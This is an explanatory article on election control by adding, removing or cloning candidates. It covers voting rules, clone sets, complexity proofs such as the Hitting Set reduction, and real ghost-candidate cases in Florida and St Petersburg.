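# Election control by adding, removing or cloning candidates

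## What does it mean to control an election through its list of candidates?

Candidate control means changing the outcome of an election by adding, removing or replacing candidates while every voter's opinion stays the same. It is a topic in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision. Computer scientists have also studied it since the late 1980s, because working out which change to the list would succeed can take a great deal of computing.

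The standard small example is a school election. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, the economist Nicolaus Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at the age of twelve against a girl named Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all had Michelle as their second choice, as Tideman supposes, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race. Charlotte was a spoiler candidate, one who does not win but whose presence changes who wins.

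Tideman held no office in that election, but he could nominate people. Theorists give the same power to an imagined chair, who decides which candidates appear on the ballot and wants a particular result. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987; in print 1992) introduced the chair and began the computational study of election control. In that paper, the voters' preferences are fixed. The chair can change only the structure of the election and cannot persuade, bribe or deceive anyone.

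### Elections and voting rules

Formally, an election consists of a finite set of candidates and a collection of votes, each ranking all the candidates from best to worst without ties. A voting rule assigns a set of winners to every election, usually one candidate but sometimes several who tie. Voters' rankings also include people who might stand but do not. When the list changes, each voter keeps the remaining candidates in the same order, so a voter who ranks A, B, C votes A, C once B withdraws.

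The simplest voting rules are scoring rules, which give each candidate points based only on their position in each voter's ranking. The candidate with the highest total wins. Under plurality, each voter gives one point to the candidate they rank first. Under k-approval, each voter gives one point to each of their top k candidates, so plurality is the case k = 1. Under veto, each voter gives one point to every candidate except the one they rank last. Under Borda, with m candidates, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on, down to 0 for their last.

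The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* introduces the field with 21 voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

For instance, 7 voters rank candidate B first, 9 rank B second and 5 rank B third, so B gets 3 × 7 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5 = 44 Borda points. The full scores are as follows.

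| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | A |
| 2-approval | 8 | 16 | 11 | 7 | B |
| Veto | 8 | 21 | 21 | 13 | B and C tie |
| Borda | 24 | 44 | 38 | 20 | B |

Under approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. A ranking doesn't determine how many candidates a voter approves, so the table above isn't enough to identify the winner. If all 21 voters approve only their first choice, A wins. If they all approve their top two, B wins. If the seven voters in the third row approve their top three, the five in the second row approve their top two and everyone else approves only their first choice, C wins with 18 approvals.

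Instant-runoff voting, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, counts the ballots in rounds. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest drops out, and those votes pass to the next remaining candidate on each ballot. This repeats until somebody has a majority. Here D drops out first, then C, whose six votes go to B, and B beats A by 13 to 8.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head comparisons. In the example this is C, who beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Some elections have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. "Condorcet voting", as Bartholdi and colleagues use the term, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and nobody otherwise.

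So the choice of rule matters a good deal, but a chair who is stuck with one rule can still change the winner by changing the list of candidates. Under plurality, A wins the four-way race. If C withdraws, C's six supporters move to B, and B wins by 13 to 8. If A withdraws instead, C beats B by 11 to 10. If B and C both withdraw, D beats A by 13 to 8. Each of the four candidates can therefore win a plurality election among these 21 people, including D, whom every voter ranks below B.

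### The control problems

Theorists express the chair's task as precise yes-or-no questions. In control by adding candidates, the input is a set C of registered candidates, a separate set A of possible spoilers, the voters' rankings of everyone in both sets, a distinguished candidate p in C, and a whole number k. The question is whether the chair can make p win by adding at most k members of A. A second version lets the chair add any number of spoilers.

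In control by deleting candidates, the input is a set of candidates, the voters' rankings, a distinguished candidate p and a limit k. The question is whether the chair can make p win by removing at most k candidates other than p. With the 21 voters above and plurality voting, the chair can make D win by removing two candidates but not by removing one. As an example of control by adding candidates, suppose only A and B are registered, and C and D are possible spoilers. B leads A by 13 to 8. Adding D changes nothing, since the voters who rank D highest all prefer B to D. Adding C takes six votes from B, so A wins.

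These are the constructive problems, in which the chair wants p to win. In the destructive problems the chair wants p to lose and does not care who benefits. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) introduced the destructive problems for control. The chair may not delete p in them, since that would make the problem trivial. According to the paper, a rational chair might settle for the destructive goal because it can be within reach when the constructive goal is not. In Condorcet voting, for example, adding candidates can never turn a loser into a winner, because whoever beat that candidate before still does, but adding one strong candidate can make the current winner lose. Deleting candidates can make a loser win, but a Condorcet winner remains one however many rivals are deleted.

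Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* that constructive and destructive control are different problems under every voting rule. For adding and deleting, an election with one voter, one candidate p and a chair who may change nothing is enough to show this. If p wins, the constructive answer is yes and the destructive answer is no. If the rule elects nobody, the constructive answer is no and the destructive answer is yes.

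### Who counts as a winner

Ties make all these questions ambiguous. Under the co-winner convention (also called "nonunique-winner"), the constructive chair succeeds if p wins or ties for first place. Under the unique-winner convention, p has to win alone. In the veto row of the table, B and C tie for first place, so a chair who favours B has nothing to do under the co-winner convention. Under the unique-winner convention, the chair has to pick the right candidate to delete. Deleting A leaves veto scores of 21 for B, 14 for C and 7 for D, so B wins alone. Deleting D leaves 18 for C, 16 for B and 8 for A, so C wins alone.

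The unique-winner convention is thus more demanding for constructive control but less demanding for destructive control, where a tie is enough to stop p from being the sole winner. Chavrimootoo and colleagues show that, for control by adding or deleting, the two conventions give the same problem if and only if the voting rule never elects more than one candidate. Condorcet voting meets this condition, but plurality, approval, veto and Borda all allow ties, so anyone stating a theorem about them has to specify the convention.

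Papers differ on whether a candidate must be the only winner or can tie for first. Bartholdi and colleagues required a unique winner, and much of the early work did the same so that results would be comparable. In *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012) argue for allowing co-winners. They say that requiring a unique winner in effect adds a tie-breaking rule to the problem, and that research on strategic voting nearly always allows co-winners. Theirs seems the better argument, but a reader comparing two papers needs to check which definition each one uses.

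Combining three actions (adding with a limit, adding without one, and deleting) with two goals and two conventions gives twelve versions of candidate control. The full list in this literature has 44 types of control. The other 32 involve adding or removing voters, or splitting the voters or the candidates into groups for a two-stage election.

### Measuring how hard control is

A chair could try every possible list. With 10 possible spoilers there are 1,024 lists, which a computer can check almost instantly. With 50 there are about a thousand trillion. Complexity theorists study whether some cleverer method avoids this growth.

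The usual dividing line between easy and hard problems is polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if the work it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. For an election, the size of the input is roughly the number of candidates times the number of voters. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time method can answer. The class NP contains those for which a polynomial-time method can check a proposed solution, however hard it was to find. Candidate control under the rules above is in NP because, if the chair proposes a list of candidates to make p win, you can check it in polynomial time by counting the votes.

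A reduction is a fast (polynomial-time) procedure that translates any instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. If X reduces to Y, a fast method for Y gives a fast method for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The NP-complete problems include hundreds of long-studied scheduling, routing and packing problems. A fast method for any one of them would solve them all, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. To show that a control problem is NP-hard, a theorist takes a known NP-complete problem and translates each instance of it into an election in which the chair can succeed exactly when that instance has a solution.

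These problems are phrased as yes-or-no questions, but a chair also wants to know which candidates to add or delete. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved in the same 2012 paper that, for adding and deleting, a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question also gives a fast way to find those candidates. To find which spoilers to add, for example, the chair can start with a pool for which the answer is yes, remove one spoiler and ask again. If the answer is still yes, that spoiler stays out; if it changes to no, the spoiler goes back in. After one pass through the pool, the remaining spoilers are the ones to add.

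Bartholdi and colleagues used these ideas to sort voting rules into classes that are still standard in the field. A rule is immune to a type of control if that control never works in any election, and susceptible otherwise. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether control is possible, and resistant if deciding this is NP-hard. The 1992 definition of "resistant" required NP-completeness, but later authors widened it to NP-hardness because the old wording excluded rules whose control problem is NP-hard but not in NP.

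Condorcet voting is immune to constructive control by adding candidates, for the reason given above, but vulnerable to constructive control by deleting them. The chair only has to count the rivals that p does not beat head to head and delete them all if there are at most k. If there are more, control is impossible. Plurality is resistant to both types of control, which Bartholdi and colleagues trace to the way candidates interact. Under plurality, the effect of adding one spoiler depends on which others are running, because they may be competing for the same voters. Under Condorcet voting, the head-to-head result between two candidates is the same whoever else stands.

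The complexity class can also depend on whether the number of added candidates is limited. Bartholdi and colleagues set a limit k for deleting but not for adding, and remarked that the choice made little difference for their rules. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, studied a rule for which it does matter. Under this rule, proposed by the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull, a candidate earns a point for every rival they beat or tie head to head. A polynomial-time method finds the chair's best list when there is no limit on added candidates, but the problem is NP-hard when there is one. Faliszewski and colleagues recommended the limited version as the standard, although Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, note that most broad surveys of control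 types have kept both.

### What the chair knows

Tideman had to guess how his classmates would vote, but the formal model of Bartholdi and colleagues assumes that the chair knows every voter's complete ranking and knows that everybody will vote sincerely. They write that these assumptions are "not intended to be realistic, but rather to be conservative".

Assuming that the chair has perfect information gives the chair an advantage. If choosing the right spoilers is NP-hard even then, it will be no easier with less information. In their paper on destructive control, Hemaspaandra and colleagues explain that complete information is a special case of any model that allows information of varying completeness, so a proof of hardness for the special case also applies to the general one. They add that the assumption is sometimes quite accurate, as in a university department where, after long discussions,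 most people know where everyone stands.

A proof that a rule is vulnerable does not show that a real chair could control the election, because it assumes information that the chair might lack. A campaign manager with a few opinion polls, for example, may be unable to carry out the method. The chair needs to know more to add candidates than to delete them, since adding requires knowing how voters would rank people who have not yet entered the race. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Cloning in Elections*, observe that a campaign manager who brings in an entirely new candidate must either pay to find out how voters rank the newcomer or risk a surprise. A near-copy of an existing candidate is much more predictable, because voters will tend to rank the copy right next to the original.

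## How does a similar candidate change who wins?

Theorists usually study the extreme case, in which every voter ranks the similar candidates next to each other, and call such candidates clones. Depending on the voting rule, adding a clone can make the original candidate lose or win.

### Clone sets

A clone set is a group of candidates such that no voter ranks an outsider between two of its members. In symbols, a set K is a clone set if, for any a and b in K and any c outside K, every voter places c either above both a and b or below both. The idea is Tideman's. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, also count two trivial cases that Tideman left out, a single candidate and the whole field. They call every other clone set non-trivial, and give this example with 15 voters:

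| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | b, c, a, d |
| 5 | d, c, b, a |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | a, d, c, b |

The only non-trivial clone set here is b and c, who are neighbours in all four rows. Ten voters also rank a and d next to each other, but the other five put d first and a last.

The previous section's example with 21 voters also contains a clone set. Every voter ranks A either first or last, so B, C and D are clones. B and C alone are not clones, because seven voters rank D between them. Thirteen voters prefer all three clones to A, but A wins under plurality with 8 votes because those thirteen split 7 to 6 between B and C.

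Two candidates are clones if no voter ranks a third between them, whether they have identical manifestos or disagree about everything. In Tideman's class election, his own voters ranked him first, so they can't have ranked him between Michelle and Charlotte. The two girls were therefore clones if all 11 of Charlotte's voters ranked Michelle second and all 12 of Michelle's voters ranked Charlotte second. Even in a large electorate, a single ballot can break up a clone set, which is why theorists also study approximate clones.

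Elkind and colleagues model cloning as an action by the chair, who replaces a candidate with a block of new ones. The block takes the original candidate's place in every voter's ranking. The chair chooses how many copies to make but not how each voter orders them. Since true copies are indistinguishable, Elkind and colleagues assume that voters order them at random, with each order equally likely.

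### Nine voters, four rules

Suppose five voters rank a over b and four rank b over a. With only these two on the ballot, a beats b by 5 to 4 under plurality, Borda and veto, and also under approval voting if each voter approves only their favourite. The table shows the effect of adding one copy, marked with a prime.

| Rule | The copy | Scores afterwards | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | a′, whom two of a's five supporters put first | a 3, a′ 2, b 4 | b |
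| Borda | b′, whom everyone ranks just below b | a 10, b 13, b′ 4 | b |
| Veto | b′, whom everyone ranks just below b | a 5, b 9, b′ 4 | b |
| Approval | a′, whom a's five supporters also approve | a 5, a′ 5, b 4 | a and a′ tie |

Under plurality, b wins even though five of the nine voters still prefer both a and a′ to b. This is vote splitting, in which similar candidates lose because they divide the same supporters. It happens only if a's supporters disagree about which copy is better. If each of the five tosses a coin, there are 32 equally likely results. In 20 of them the votes split 3 to 2 and b wins alone. In another 10 they split 4 to 1 and b ties for first place, and in the last 2 all five choose the same copy and b loses as before. So b wins outright 62.5% of the time. A copy of b would not help b here, because it could only divide b's own four votes.

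Under Borda, by contrast, adding the similar candidate b′ helps b. If all nine voters rank b′ just below b, b gains one point from each of them. Candidate a gains only five points, from the voters who rank a above b and therefore above b′. The score goes from 5–4 for a to 13–10 for b. Theorists call this effect teaming.

Teaming under Borda depends on the voters agreeing about which of the two copies is better. Each of the nine voters gives one extra point to whichever of b and b′ they rank higher. If five voters prefer b and four prefer b′, b ends up with 9 points, b′ with 8, and a still wins with 10. One of the pair wins alone only if at least seven voters prefer it to the other. If each voter ranks the pair by coin toss, this happens only 18% of the time. The ideal partner under Borda is thus a slightly worse version of the candidate that everybody recognises as worse, whereas a spoiler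 under plurality should be as attractive as the original.

Under veto, the candidate with the fewest last places wins. Before the copy b′ enters, b has five last places and a has four. If everyone ranks b′ just below b, all five of b's last places pass to b′, and b has none. However the voters order b and b′, the five last places are divided between them, so one of the two has at most two, which is fewer than a's four. This is vote splitting again, but the votes being split are votes against a candidate. Berker and colleagues use veto as their example of a rule under which clones help the candidate they copy.

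Under Borda or veto, the clone b′ may win instead of b if voters prefer it. Elkind and colleagues count this as a success. They point out that it suits a company selling both Coke Light and Coke Zero, or a party that wants the seat and doesn't mind who fills it. It would be a worse result for a politician who had persuaded a friend to stand and then lost to that friend.

In the approval row, a and a′ tie because the same five people approve both. Voters can approve both candidates, so adding a′ doesn't split a's support. A copy of b would likewise tie with b on 4. Under the unique-winner convention, a chair who adds a′ to stop a from winning has technically succeeded, though the office still goes to a or to a′, whom the voters rank right next to a. This assumes that voters approve both copies or neither. If a's supporters each approved only the copy they liked best, the scores could be 3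 for a, 2 for a′ and 4 for b, and b would win, as under plurality.

A chair who wants b to win should therefore clone a under plurality and clone b under Borda or veto. The opposite choices fail in this election. Under veto, cloning a spreads a's four last places over two candidates, which puts b further behind. Under Borda, cloning a raises b's score from 4 to 8, but either a or a′ would have at least 10. Under instant-runoff voting, one of the rules that ignore clones, a′ would drop out first with 2 votes. Those votes would pass to a, who would beat b by 5 to 4.

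### Two models from one maker

Under 2-approval, a copy can have either effect. Elkind and colleagues imagine a website that asks readers to name their two favourite digital cameras. Sixty percent of the readers prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the other 40% prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony. If each brand enters one model, every reader names Nikon, and Nikon wins. If Sony enters two similar models, the Sony fans are likely to name both, in which case a Sony camera wins.

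| Entries | Sony | Nikon | Kodak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model each | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Two Sony models | 60% and 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Two Nikon models, readers evenly divided | 60% | 50% and 50% | 40% |

Sony's share doesn't rise in the second row. Sony fans have only two places to fill, so the extra Sony model pushes Nikon off their ballots, and Nikon's share falls from 100% to 40%. Nikon would gain nothing by adding a second model, because the Kodak fans would still have room for only one Nikon model.

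The last row is not in the published example, but it follows from the same preferences. Suppose Nikon is the only maker to enter two models. Each reader has one place left after naming their favourite brand. If readers divide evenly between the two Nikons, each Nikon gets 50% and Sony wins with 60%. A second model therefore hurts a brand that many people rank second, although it helps one that many people rank first.

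The single-model contest may not have given the fairer result, since Sony is the first choice of 60% of readers and would beat either rival head to head, while Nikon is nobody's first choice. Clones are a concern because they make the result depend on how many models each company enters, which has nothing to do with what readers think of the cameras.

### Similar platforms

In the governor's race in Oregon in 1934, two Republicans lost to a Democrat without anyone having planned it. Joe Dunne had narrowly beaten Peter Zimmerman in the Republican primary, and Zimmerman then ran as an independent. Berker and colleagues give the result:

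| Candidate | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| Charles Martin (Democrat) | 116,677 |
| Peter Zimmerman (independent) | 95,519 |
| Joe Dunne (Republican) | 86,923 |

Together, the two Republicans took 61% of these votes. This suggests vote splitting, but plurality ballots record only first choices, so nobody can be sure that either man would have beaten Martin without the other in the race. If Dunne had withdrawn and all his supporters had still voted for one of the other two, Zimmerman would have needed about 62% of them to win. In the reverse case, Dunne would have needed about 66% of Zimmerman's. Those shares are plausible because the two men had just competed for the same nomination, although an independent may also attract people who would never vote for the party's official candidate.

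In Arizona in 2010, Steve May, a Republican operative and former state legislator, recruited street people in Tempe to run as Green Party candidates. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *GOP recruits street people to run on Green ticket in Arizona* reprints a New York Times report on the case. The party was too poor to field candidates across the state, so write-in contenders could easily win its primaries and get onto the November ballot. One recruit, Benjamin Pearcy, listed a Starbucks as his campaign office. May admitted that the recruits might take votes from the Democrats but insisted that they were real candidates. The Democrats filed complaints with prosecutors, and the Green Party urged its supporters to avoid the recruits.

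The plan had little effect in the race where it is easiest to check. One of May's recruits, a pedicab driver named Anthony Goshorn, ran for the state Senate in District 17. The Arizona Secretary of State's *State of Arizona Official Canvass* (2010) lists 21,783 votes for the Democrat, David Schapira, 18,827 for the Republican and 784 for Goshorn. Schapira won by nearly 3,000 votes, more than Goshorn could have taken from him. Pearcy had withdrawn before the election, on 13 September, according to the Secretary of State's *Withdrawn or Removed Candidates* (2010). May, who was himself running for the state House, withdrew the same day.

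Goshorn's opinions were quite different from the Democrat's. He opposed higher taxes and wanted God in the classroom. But like the Democrat, he appealed to voters on the left, because of the word "Green" on the ballot. Someone who liked the Greens best and the Democrats second would have expressed a real preference for the Greens by voting for him, but the party had disowned him.

### Similar names

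A candidate who shares a rival's name takes votes through confusion. Most people who voted for Zimmerman presumably wanted Zimmerman to win, but a person who marks the wrong one of two men called Rodríguez has voted for someone they didn't mean to choose. If every voter knew exactly who each candidate was, candidates with similar platforms would still split the vote because some voters prefer each one, but namesakes would mostly stop splitting it.

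In 2020, José Javier Rodríguez, the Democratic incumbent in Florida's Senate District 37, faced Alex Rodríguez, a machine parts salesman running without a party. According to NBC Miami, Alex Rodríguez took more than 6,000 votes, and the Republican, Ileana García, beat the incumbent by 32 votes. Prosecutors accused Frank Artiles, a former Republican state senator, of recruiting Alex Rodríguez as a "ghost candidate" and paying him to draw votes from the incumbent. Florida Politics' *Frank Artiles gets 60 days in jail, probation* puts the payment at nearly $48,000, and Floodlight's *‘They stole an election’; Former Florida senator convicted in ‘ghost candidates’ scandal* puts it at $44,000. The defence called the money a business loan.

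Nobody knows how many of those 6,000 people mistook one Rodríguez for the other, and some may have wanted a candidate from neither party. But the incumbent would have kept his seat if only 33 of them had voted for him and the rest had stayed home. That makes the Florida race much stronger evidence of a successful spoiler than the Oregon one, where the winner would have changed only if a clear majority of one candidate's supporters had moved the same way.

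Local 10's *Former Sen. Frank Artiles gets jail, probation after guilty verdict* (2024) reports that a jury convicted Artiles on 30 September 2024 of making campaign contributions above the $1,000 limit, conspiring to do so, and procuring a false candidate oath. The jury acquitted him on a fourth count, about a voter registration form. In November the judge sentenced him to 60 days in jail and five years' probation, but withheld adjudication, so he does not have the status of a convicted felon, and stayed the sentence pending an appeal. Artiles appealed the next month, according to Florida Politics' *Frank Artiles appeals conviction in ‘ghost candidate’ case*.

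CBS News notes that it is legal to put a ghost candidate on the ballot but illegal to pay for one. At the sentencing, covered in WSVN's *Former state Sen. Frank Artiles sentenced to 5 years probation*, the judge similarly described the overall scheme as "mostly legal". Artiles's offences concerned money and paperwork, and did not include adding a candidate to change the winner, which is the act that the theory of control studies.

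In a widely reported case in St Petersburg in 2021, Boris Vishnevsky, a member of the city's Legislative Assembly from the liberal Yabloko party, ran against two other men called Boris Vishnevsky, both of whom had changed their names before the vote. RFE/RL's *Russian Candidate Targeted By Doppelganger Contenders Defeated In Local Duma Election* identifies one as an official with ties to the ruling party, United Russia, and the other as a salesman for a car-repair company. The two men also changed their appearance, and The Moscow Times (2021) describes an official poster on which all three candidates have similar haircuts and white-flecked beards.

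All three Vishnevskys lost to United Russia's Sergei Solovyov. The defeat alone doesn't prove that the doubles made the original Vishnevsky lose, and the official count is also open to question. Meduza's *Dishonoring the beloved city* (2021) reports that observers found dozens of violations after voting ended, including safes full of ballots that were left out of view of the cameras overnight.

Before the vote, Vishnevsky asked the city's election officials to print his rivals' previous names on the ballot. They refused. According to Meduza's *The doppelgangers spoiling one St. Petersburg lawmaker’s campaign are here to stay* (2021), they ruled that this was necessary only if the candidates' full names matched, including the patronymic, the middle name that Russians take from their father. The doubles had kept their own patronymics. In Belogorsk, in Russia's Far East, the journalist Natalya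 Mikhailova faced two rivals who had the same full name as she did, including the patronymic, according to RFE/RL's *Three Of A Kind*.

In April 2023 St Petersburg's assembly passed what Yabloko calls the "Vishnevsky Amendment". Candidates in the city who have changed their names within a year before an election must now show the old name on the ballot, according to a press release on Yabloko's *Congresses and Docs* page. This deals directly with the confusion, and a different voting rule would help less. Under instant-runoff voting, for example, a confused voter's ballot would transfer from an eliminated double to the real Vishnevsky only if the voter had also ranked him.

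Disclosure can't help when candidates' similar names are genuine. In a 2017 council election in Ferguslie Park, Scotland, the Conservative John McIntyre won a seat while an independent called John Goudie McIntyre was also standing. Many people suspected that voters had meant to choose the independent, according to The Spectator Australia's *Barometer* (2021).

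## How hard is it to choose whom to add or remove under plurality voting?

Tideman changed the result of his class election by nominating one more candidate after a quick calculation. A chair who must choose among many possible spoilers has a much harder task, because plurality is resistant to constructive control by both adding and deleting candidates. Bartholdi and colleagues proved this by translating two well-known hard problems into elections.

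### The puzzle

The puzzle for adding candidates is called Hitting Set. Given m elements, n sets made up of those elements, and a limit K, the task is to decide whether you can pick at most K elements so that every set contains at least one of them. A school faces this puzzle if it wants to invite at most K students to a meeting but needs a member of every club there.

Bartholdi and colleagues use an example with five elements, a limit of two and these nine sets:

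{1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 5}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 5}

The answer is yes, and the only solution is to pick 2 and 5. The list contains all ten possible groups of three elements except {1, 3, 4}. A pair misses only the group made up of the other three elements, so 2 and 5 miss only {1, 3, 4}. Every other pair misses a group on the list. For example, 1 and 2 miss {3, 4, 5}.

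Few instances are this simple. With 100 elements and a limit of 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 20. Hitting Set is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds the answer.

### From the puzzle to an election

The election has three registered candidates: c, whom the chair wants to elect, c′, who is currently winning, and d. Each element of the puzzle becomes a possible spoiler, so the example has five, b1 to b5. Bartholdi and colleagues then choose the voters as follows.

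| Voters | Number | In the example | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supporters of c | 2n − m | 13 | c first |
| Supporters of c′ | 2n − m − 1 | 12 | c′ first |
| Supporters of d | 2n − K − 1 | 15 | d first |
| One voter for each set | n | 9 | the spoilers in that set, then c′ |
| Two voters for each spoiler | 2m | 10 | that spoiler, then c for one voter and c′ for the other |

The rest of each ranking doesn't matter, because c, c′ and d are always on the ballot and so no vote can pass further down than the table shows. Bartholdi and colleagues call the voters in the last row "single voters" because each cares about a single spoiler.

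If the chair adds nobody, c′ gets 12 votes from supporters, 9 from the set voters and 5 from the single voters, for a total of 26. Candidate c gets 13 + 5 = 18, and d gets 15. If the chair adds b2, six set voters leave c′ for b2, because element 2 is in six of the nine sets. Two single voters also move to b2, one from c and one from c′. That leaves c′ with 19 votes and c with 17.

| Spoilers added | c | c′ | d | Result |
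| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 | 26 | 15 | c′ wins |
| b2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | c′ wins |
| b1 and b2 | 16 | 16 | 15 | c and c′ tie |
| b2 and b5 | 16 | 15 | 15 | c wins |
| b1, b2 and b5 | 15 | 14 | 15 | c and d tie |
| All five | 13 | 12 | 15 | d wins |

The chair has 32 possible lists, and only the one with b2 and b5 makes c the sole winner. To see why this has to match the puzzle's solution, suppose the chair adds s spoilers and that u of the sets contain none of them. The scores are then

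- c: 2n − s
- c′: 2n − 1 − s + u
- d: 2n − K − 1

Candidate c beats c′ only if u = 0, which means that the chosen spoilers hit every set. Candidate c beats d only if s is at most K, which means that the chair has kept to the puzzle's limit. The two conditions together are exactly the Hitting Set question. The spoilers themselves pose no threat, because none of them can get more than n + 2 votes. (The construction needs enough sets for this to be well below c's score. Having at least m + 3 sets suffices, and a theorist can always reach that number by listing some sets twice.)

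The election has only 7n − K − 2 voters, so a computer can write it down quickly. A fast method for choosing spoilers could therefore be used to solve Hitting Set quickly.

The worked example in the 1992 paper mistakenly lists 16 supporters of d. The paper's formula, 2n − K − 1, gives 18 − 2 − 1 = 15. With 16, adding b2 and b5 would leave c and d tied on 16 votes each, and no choice of spoilers would make c the sole winner.

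The proof also depends on the unique-winner convention. If a tie for first place counted as success, the chair in the example could succeed by adding any two or three spoilers. Giving c′ and d one more supporter each fixes this, because c then wins or ties exactly when the chosen spoilers solve the puzzle.

### Why the proof needs a third candidate

Candidate d keeps the chair from succeeding by adding every spoiler. Without d, the chair in the example could add all five spoilers and c would beat c′ by 13 to 12. Among the single voters, each added spoiler takes one vote from c and one from c′, while d loses none. If the chair adds too many spoilers, both c and c′ fall behind d.

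Bartholdi and colleagues needed d because their version of the problem sets no limit on how many candidates the chair may add. They chose that version partly because it tests the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, an economic principle that requires the winner to remain the winner when other candidates are removed. Plurality violates the principle whenever a newcomer turns a loser into a winner. Their theorem implies that it is NP-hard to tell whether c could gain from such a violation in a given election.

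If the same election allows at most K additions, K takes the place of d and the chair's problem is just as hard. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that accepting a longer list than necessary doesn't make the task easier, because finding even one list that works is NP-hard.

### Why the effects don't add up

Spoilers can't be rated one at a time, because the effect of adding one depends on which others are already running. At the start, c′ leads c by eight votes. Adding b2 alone cuts the lead by six, because six set voters leave c′. If b5 is already running, adding b2 cuts the lead by only three, because b5 has already taken the voters for {2, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 5}. If any three of the others are running, all nine set voters have already left c′, so adding b2 doesn't cut the lead at all. It takes one vote from c and one from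 c′, which only helps d.

The shortcut of adding the most damaging spoiler first, then the most damaging of the rest, and so on, works in the example but can fail even in a smaller one. Take six sets and three spoilers, x, y and z, with a limit of two. Spoiler y is in three of the sets, z is in the other three, and x is in two of y's sets and two of z's. The shortcut starts with x, who takes four voters from c′. That leaves one set that only y can hit and one that only z can hit, so the chair would need all three spoilers. With only two, c ties with d. The right choice is y and z, who take three voters each and so all six between them.

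Bartholdi and colleagues explain the difficulty intuitively by this interaction between candidates, but their proof relies on the translation from Hitting Set. Interaction alone does not make a problem hard. Under plurality, for example, clones also compete for the same voters, yet a successful set of clones is easy to compute.

Bartholdi and colleagues also expected the time needed for any NP-complete problem to grow exponentially with the size of the input. That turned out to be wrong for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity. The running time still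 grows faster than any polynomial, so the theorems on election control still hold. The algorithm is also of no use to a chair, because Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

### Removing candidates

Deletions interact too, even in very small elections. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with seven voters:

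| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Candidate c wins under plurality with three votes, against two each for a and b and none for d. Removing any one of the other three candidates leaves c ahead by 3 to 2, but removing any two makes c lose by 4 to 3. For example, a wins if the chair removes b and d. If the chair removed only b, b's two supporters would vote for d instead of a.

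Bartholdi and colleagues use a different puzzle, Exact Cover by 3-Sets, to prove that choosing which candidates to remove is NP-hard. You are given a set of elements, whose number is a multiple of three, and a list of three-element subsets. The task is to decide whether you can pick some of the subsets so that every element is in exactly one of them. With 18 elements, for example, you would need six subsets that don't overlap.

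In this election, the chair may remove at most six candidates. There is one candidate for each set and one for each element, along with the chair's favourite c, the current leader w, and six fillers. At the start, w has five votes, each set candidate and each element candidate has four, and c and the fillers have none. If the chair removes a set candidate, one of its four votes goes to c and the other three go to the candidates for the three elements in that set, one each.

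All other voters rank at least seven candidates above c, including the six fillers, so none of them will vote for c after six removals. Candidate c can therefore gain at most one vote per removal. Since w's five supporters always vote together for somebody other than c, c needs six votes to win, and the chair has to use all six removals on set candidates. If the six sets don't overlap, every element candidate rises from four votes to five, and c wins with six. If two of the sets share an element, that element's candidate gains at least two votes and at least ties with c. The chair can thus make c win only by removing six set candidates whose sets form an exact cover.

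Each removal here helps c but also helps three of c's rivals. In the proof for adding candidates, each addition hurts c′ but also hurts c. In both cases the chair has to find a combination whose side effects are small enough, and this search encodes the puzzle.

### Adding or removing voters

Changing the electorate is much easier for a chair under plurality. In the earlier example with 21 voters, 8 rank A first, 7 rank B first and 6 rank C first. Suppose the chair wants C to win alone. If the chair can register new voters, three who rank C first are enough, and there is no reason to register anyone else. If the chair can remove voters instead, A and B must both fall to five votes, so the chair removes three of A's supporters and two of B's.

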